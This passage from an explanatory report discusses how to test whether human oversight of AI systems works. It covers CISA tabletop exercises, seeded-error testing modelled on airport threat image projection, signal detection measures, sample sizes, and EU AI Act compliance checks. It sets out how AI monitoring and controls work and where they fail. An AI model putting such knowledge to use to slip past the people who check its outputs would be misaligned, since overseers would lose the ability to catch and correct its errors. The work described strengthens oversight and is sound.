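The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has run tabletop exercises on security incidents that involve AI. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an invented event without operating any real systems. Akin Gump's *CISA, JCDC, Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* (2024) reported that the first one, on 13 June 2024, brought together more than 50 AI experts and was the federal government's first with private companies. According to CISA, participants worked through how their organisations would share information and respond to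 a simulated cyberattack on a system that used AI.

A second exercise followed. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, both aimed to find out what organisations need to share about AI incidents beyond what they already share about ordinary cyberattacks. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook for companies and governments that drew on the lessons. The agency's announcements describe aims and participants but give no scores, so outsiders can't tell how well the participants coped or how long they took to agree on what had happened.

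AI companies have published far more about real incidents than about drills. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for safety drills at least once a year. A drill resembling the alert of 27 June might have shown how unclear it was who could order a pause, though the right drill is easier to identify in hindsight.

Tabletop exercises are good for finding out whether people know whom to call. The claims office could run a half-hour exercise with its bank and its software supplier to learn who can recall a payment at 18:15 and whether anyone at the supplier answers the phone then. These exercises don't test the hardest part of an overseer's job, which is noticing an incident, because the organiser announces it.

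## Testing whether the oversight works

Exercises and paused simulations show how staff react to a staged fault and what they know about it, but not how many wrong decisions they miss on an ordinary day. To measure that, the hypothetical claims office has to give its clerks claims with known errors and count how many they catch. The same count can show whether two reviewers catch more errors than one on the office's own claims.

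### Why the override rate says little

The easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that people change or reject. Some official guidance relies on it. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents, some of which warn that an algorithm's decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with it too often.

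The override rate alone doesn't show how well a clerk catches errors. If 12 of the day's 240 decisions are wrong, a clerk who flags 70 percent of the wrong decisions and 5 percent of the correct ones flags about 20 cases, or 8.3 percent, and catches about eight errors. A colleague who flagged 20 cases at random would have the same override rate but would catch one error on average. A falling rate is also ambiguous, because the clerk may have stopped reading or the agents may have improved. If the agents' error rate fell from 5 to 1 percent, the careful clerk's override rate would drop to 5.7 percent without any change in how she works.

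Green also cites several experiments in which people who overrode algorithms tended to make the results worse. A manager who demands more overrides may therefore get more of them without catching more errors.

### Telling skill from readiness to flag

Because a clerk's hit rate also rises when she flags more readily, signal detection theory measures her skill and her readiness to flag separately. It assumes that every case gives her some amount of doubt, and that her doubts about correct decisions follow a bell curve, while her doubts about wrong decisions follow the same curve shifted upwards. She flags a case when her doubt passes a threshold. The distance between the two curves, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well she tells wrong decisions from correct ones. The position of her threshold, c, measures how much doubt she needs to flag a case.

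d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, which any spreadsheet can do. For 70 percent z is 0.524, and for 5 percent it is −1.645. The clerk's d′ is therefore 0.524 + 1.645, or 2.17, and her c is −½ × (0.524 − 1.645), or 0.56. If her d′ were zero, she couldn't tell wrong decisions from right ones. A c of zero would put her threshold halfway between the curves, so her positive c means she is reluctant to flag decisions.

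| Clerk | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Cases flagged (of 240) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 5% | 2.17 | 0.56 | 20 |
| Ben | 85% | 13% | 2.16 | 0.04 | 40 |
| Clara | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 54 |

Ben catches more errors than Anna, but he is no better at judging claims. If the supervisor wants Anna to match Ben's hit rate, she can ask Anna to flag decisions on weaker suspicion and accept about 18 more false alarms a shift. Clara catches as many errors as Anna only by flagging four times as many correct decisions, so Clara needs training.

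The measure d′ assumes that clerks' doubts about right and wrong decisions follow two normal curves, but real doubts may not. Clerks can easily spot some wrong decisions if they open the right document, but can't detect them otherwise. This makes d′ safer for comparing clerks on similar cases than as an exact measure of ability.

The office can get the false-alarm rate from daily work because somebody re-examines every flagged case. The hit rate is harder to measure because nobody knows how many errors a clerk missed. Of the 220 cases that Anna approves in a shift, about 3.6 are wrong. If a colleague decided 300 of her approved cases again from scratch, at 8 minutes each, the work would take 40 hours and find about five missed errors. Measuring the hit rate with seeded errors takes much less time.

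### False weapons in real bags

Airports have tested their staff with seeded errors for decades. Screeners who examine X-ray images of luggage almost never see a real bomb, so an airport can't judge them by the bombs they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the principle to a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

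The software adds false weapons to the images of 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the weapon was a projection. If it was, the screener has to examine the image again without it, because the bag might also contain a real weapon. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The projections also give screeners regular feedback and more weapons to find, which should counteract the tendency to miss rare items.

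*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examines how many projections it takes to score a screener reliably, using 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Reliability here is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners on average missed more than a tenth of them.

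A reliability of 0.7 is enough to sort people into rough groups. Where a score has consequences for the person, Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.8 takes about 170 projections and reaching 0.9 takes about 390, according to the standard formula for lengthening a test, which fitted the airport's data. If a claims clerk met three seeded errors a shift, and if clerks differed from each other as much as screeners do, reaching 0.9 would take about 129 shifts. The office should therefore use individual scores to offer practice, not to decide who keeps the job.

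Screeners with better projection scores also did better in the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. This suggests that scores on false weapons help predict who will find real ones, though earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study that Buser and colleagues describe found a modest correlation in one set of data and none in another. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling data over time, using a large and representative library of images, and allowing for differences in difficulty.

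Because the tests run all day, they also show when people's performance drops. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which checkpoint screeners' hit rate fell by 2 percent after ten minutes of heavy work and then declined faster and faster. An office could use its own test results to decide how long a clerk should review before taking a break.

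### Seeding errors in the claims office

The analyst could add six seeded errors to the 240 cases in a shift, or 2.5 percent, which is within the airports' range. She would copy closed claims in which an agent made a mistake, change the names and dates, and put them in the queue with the agent's wrong proposal. Reading all six would take the clerks 18 minutes. The library of seeded errors should contain easy and hard ones in about the proportions the office has met. It should also include some faults that the present agents don't have, since the National Academies call for methods to test people and AI together at and beyond the limits of the AI system. The library can't include errors that nobody discovered, so the measured hit rate will probably be somewhat too high.

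The tests lose their value if staff learn to recognise them. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 projections and judged that 34 percent showed a visible flaw, such as a gun that seemed to pass through a shoe, or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent when the software put the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8 percent when the weapon was in a bag. A screener who looks for these flaws instead of weapons will score well and may miss a real gun.

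Clerks can also recognize seeded claims from other clues, for example if the customer has no earlier correspondence or if all six arrive just after nine. Before using the library, the analyst could show 20 claims to an experienced person from another department, tossing a coin each time to choose a seeded or a real one. Someone guessing would identify 15 or more correctly about 2 percent of the time, so a score that high means the seeded claims need more work. The office should tell clerks that it runs tests, as the airport did, but not which cases are tests.

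A seeded error can also escape into the real world. An airport projection is only a picture, but a wrong claim that a clerk approves could trigger a payment or a letter. The office can prevent this in several ways:

- It uses invented customers or copies of closed claims, and never alters a live one.
- The payment and mailing systems hold a list of the seeded case numbers, which clerks can't see, and refuse to act on them.
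- At the end of each shift the analyst checks that all six cases have come back.
- She removes them from the agents' error statistics and from any data that the supplier uses to train the agents.

Clerks must treat every suspicious case as real until the software identifies it as a test, because a clerk who thinks a case is probably a test may let a genuine fault wait.

### How many seeded errors a comparison needs

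One shift proves nothing. With a true hit rate of 70 percent, the clerks would catch three or fewer of six seeded errors about one shift in four. To compare two arrangements, the office can use the standard formula for the difference between two percentages:

errors per arrangement = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The factor 7.85 gives the office an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference as large as the one between p₁ and p₂, and a 5 percent chance of finding a difference in either direction when there is none. For one reviewer at 70 percent and a pair at 84.7 percent, the calculation is 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.13) / 0.0216, or about 124 seeded errors for each arrangement. At six seeded errors a shift, the test takes 21 shifts for each arrangement, or 42 in total.

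| Hit rate with two reviewers, against 70% with one | What it assumes | Seeded errors per arrangement | Shifts per arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | The reviewers' misses are independent | 52 | 9 |
| 84.7% | Their misses correlate at 0.3 | 124 | 21 |
| 76.8% | The same, and each reads less carefully because of the other | 659 | 110 |

An office can detect a large benefit in about two months, but detecting a small one would take most of a year. If 42 shifts show no difference, any gain is probably smaller than the office hoped.

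The office should choose the arrangement at random each morning. If it tried one reviewer in March and two in April, an update to the agents could produce the whole difference. It also needs separate shifts with a single reviewer, because people check less when they know a colleague will check too, so the results of one member of a pair don't show how well that person would do alone. Since a second reviewer doubles the hours, the office should also test giving one clerk six minutes per case instead of three. This is the obvious alternative use of the money, but none of the studies of pairs described earlier made that comparison.

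### Measuring how often two reviewers miss the same error

The shifts with two reviewers also show how far their misses overlap. Suppose the two clerks separately read all 124 seeded errors:

| | Second clerk caught it | Second clerk missed it |
|---|---|---|
| First clerk caught it | 69 | 18 |
| First clerk missed it | 18 | 19 |

Each clerk missed 37 errors, or 29.8 percent, and both missed the same 19, or 15.3 percent. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only 0.298², or 8.9 percent. Rearranging the earlier two-reviewer formula gives the correlation:

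r = (0.153 − 0.089) / (0.298 × 0.702) = 0.31

With 124 errors, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.5. If the clerks have different miss rates, q₁ and q₂, the 0.089 becomes q₁q₂ and the denominator becomes the square root of q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂).

The office can't calculate this from ordinary errors, because it never learns about the ones that both clerks missed. It would know only about the 69 that both caught and the 18 that each caught alone. If it assumed that the clerks' misses were independent, it would estimate that both missed 18 × 18 / 69, or about 5, when the real number is 19.

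The 19 errors are worth more attention than the coefficient. If most of them depended on a photograph neither clerk opened, the office should change the screen or give one clerk the job of checking photographs.

### What else to time and count

The hit rate covers single decisions. An arrangement can also fail because people notice a pattern too late or don't pass on what they know, so the office should record a few other things:

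- Time to notice runs from the first wrong output of a faulty agent to the first time somebody flags it. On the day of the burst-pipe refusals, it was at most 2 hours and 40 minutes.
- Time to stop runs from that flag to the moment when somebody confirms that the agent has stopped. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
- Missed handovers are open tasks that the outgoing clerk knew about and the incoming clerk didn't carry out on time. The analyst can find them by comparing handover notes with the log.
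- Ignored flags are correct warnings that didn't change the outcome. If there are many, the clerks may be excellent and the office still unsafe.

The National Academies recommend keeping a repository where users and supervisors record an AI system's erroneous, unusual or unexpected behaviour, and analysing the records routinely. The repository would also be the claims office's main source of new seeded errors.

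### Evidence before reliance

An office can run these tests after it starts using its agents, but Green argues that public authorities should have to do much of the work first. He sorted the 41 policies into those that restrict fully automated decisions, those that stress human discretion and those that require "meaningful" human oversight. He concluded that the great majority of research shows people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. He thinks the policies therefore do harm, because they make a flawed algorithm look safe and shift the blame from the officials who bought it to the employees who use it.

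One of Green's examples is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that let judges consult COMPAS, the risk-scoring program from the group experiment, when sentencing offenders. The court relied on the judge's discretion as the safeguard, and it upheld the sentence under appeal because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose if it isn't allowed to change sentences, and that if it does change them, there needs to be evidence that judges can use it properly.

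Green proposes assuming by default that human oversight doesn't work. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, and then run laboratory tests of people using it, first with members of the public and then with the professionals it is meant for. It would publish its case for review by the public or an elected body, and keep monitoring after adoption. Green does not want the algorithm to decide alone. If an algorithm needs frequent overrides, he would improve it or stop using it.

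Sterz and colleagues read the research less pessimistically, calling the results mixed and pointing to studies in which operators did find a system's errors. Design can also help. In one method, the program produces a short list of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the list has only one entry, the program decides alone, and otherwise a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, people who chose from such lists were more accurate. Green himself expects some improvement from further research, for instance from asking people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

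These replies weaken Green's forecast more than his procedure. Some arrangements work, which is a reason to test whether a particular one does. The Swedish mammography trial is the kind of evidence he asks for.

The harder objection is that laboratory results may not hold in practice. The National Academies describe a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that was about as accurate as specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand, because of local conditions that the developers discovered only in the field. Human oversight that works in the laboratory could fail in the same way, so monitoring after adoption matters at least as much as testing before it. How strictly to apply the presumption should depend on whether mistakes come to light. A wrongly refused customer usually complains, and the office can still pay, but a defendant who spends an extra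 year in prison because of a wrong score may never be able to prove the error.

The claims office could collect its first evidence without risk to customers by giving clerks closed claims along with a new agent's proposals. At the usual error rate of 5 percent, clerks would have to read 2,480 claims to encounter 124 errors, which would take 124 hours. The analyst could shorten the test by including a higher proportion of errors, but people find a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the result would overstate how well the oversight works.

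### Testing compliance with the law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't say how anyone should check that oversight is effective. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a range of methods between two extremes. At one end, an auditor works through a checklist. At the other, researchers watch overseers at work for a set time and measure whether they detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override correctly. The difference shows when both are applied to the same duties:

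| Article 14 wants overseers to be able to | A checklist asks | A test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Detect anomalies and unexpected performance | Has she had training? | Hit rate on seeded errors |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Has somebody told her about it? | Errors she catches with the agent's proposal in view, and without it |
| Disregard or reverse an output | Does the software allow it? | Share of her correct objections that changed the outcome |
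| Stop the system safely | Is there a stop button? | Time until every agent has stopped |

The checklist questions come from Langer, Lazar and Baum or follow their examples, and the claims office could use the measures. Some duties are easy to test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements to methods of verification. One of its checks is that a person can take control at any time, which an auditor can confirm by pressing the override button.

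Checklists are cheap, but an office can satisfy every item on one and still catch none of the AI system's errors. It is also hard to know when a checklist is complete, since an auditor could ask about the overseer's skills, the length of her shift and many other details. Tests show whether the oversight works, but they require people who know how to run them. Their results may not transfer to another workplace, and it is unclear whether an organisation must repeat them after each software update or change of staff. The 2026 version of *On the complexities of testing for compliance with human oversight requirements* lists the timing of repeat tests among the main difficulties. One solution it suggests is to start with a checklist and add a test where the answers aren't clear enough.

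Neither method works well for duties that have no agreed right answer. The Act aims to protect fundamental rights such as fair treatment, but fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once, so a tester can't simply count the unfair decisions that an overseer missed. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards small firms won't know whether they comply, while almost any arrangement could pass, because an organisation can justify afterwards whatever it did. An office can guard against this by writing down, before the test starts, what hit rate and stopping time would lead it to change the arrangement.
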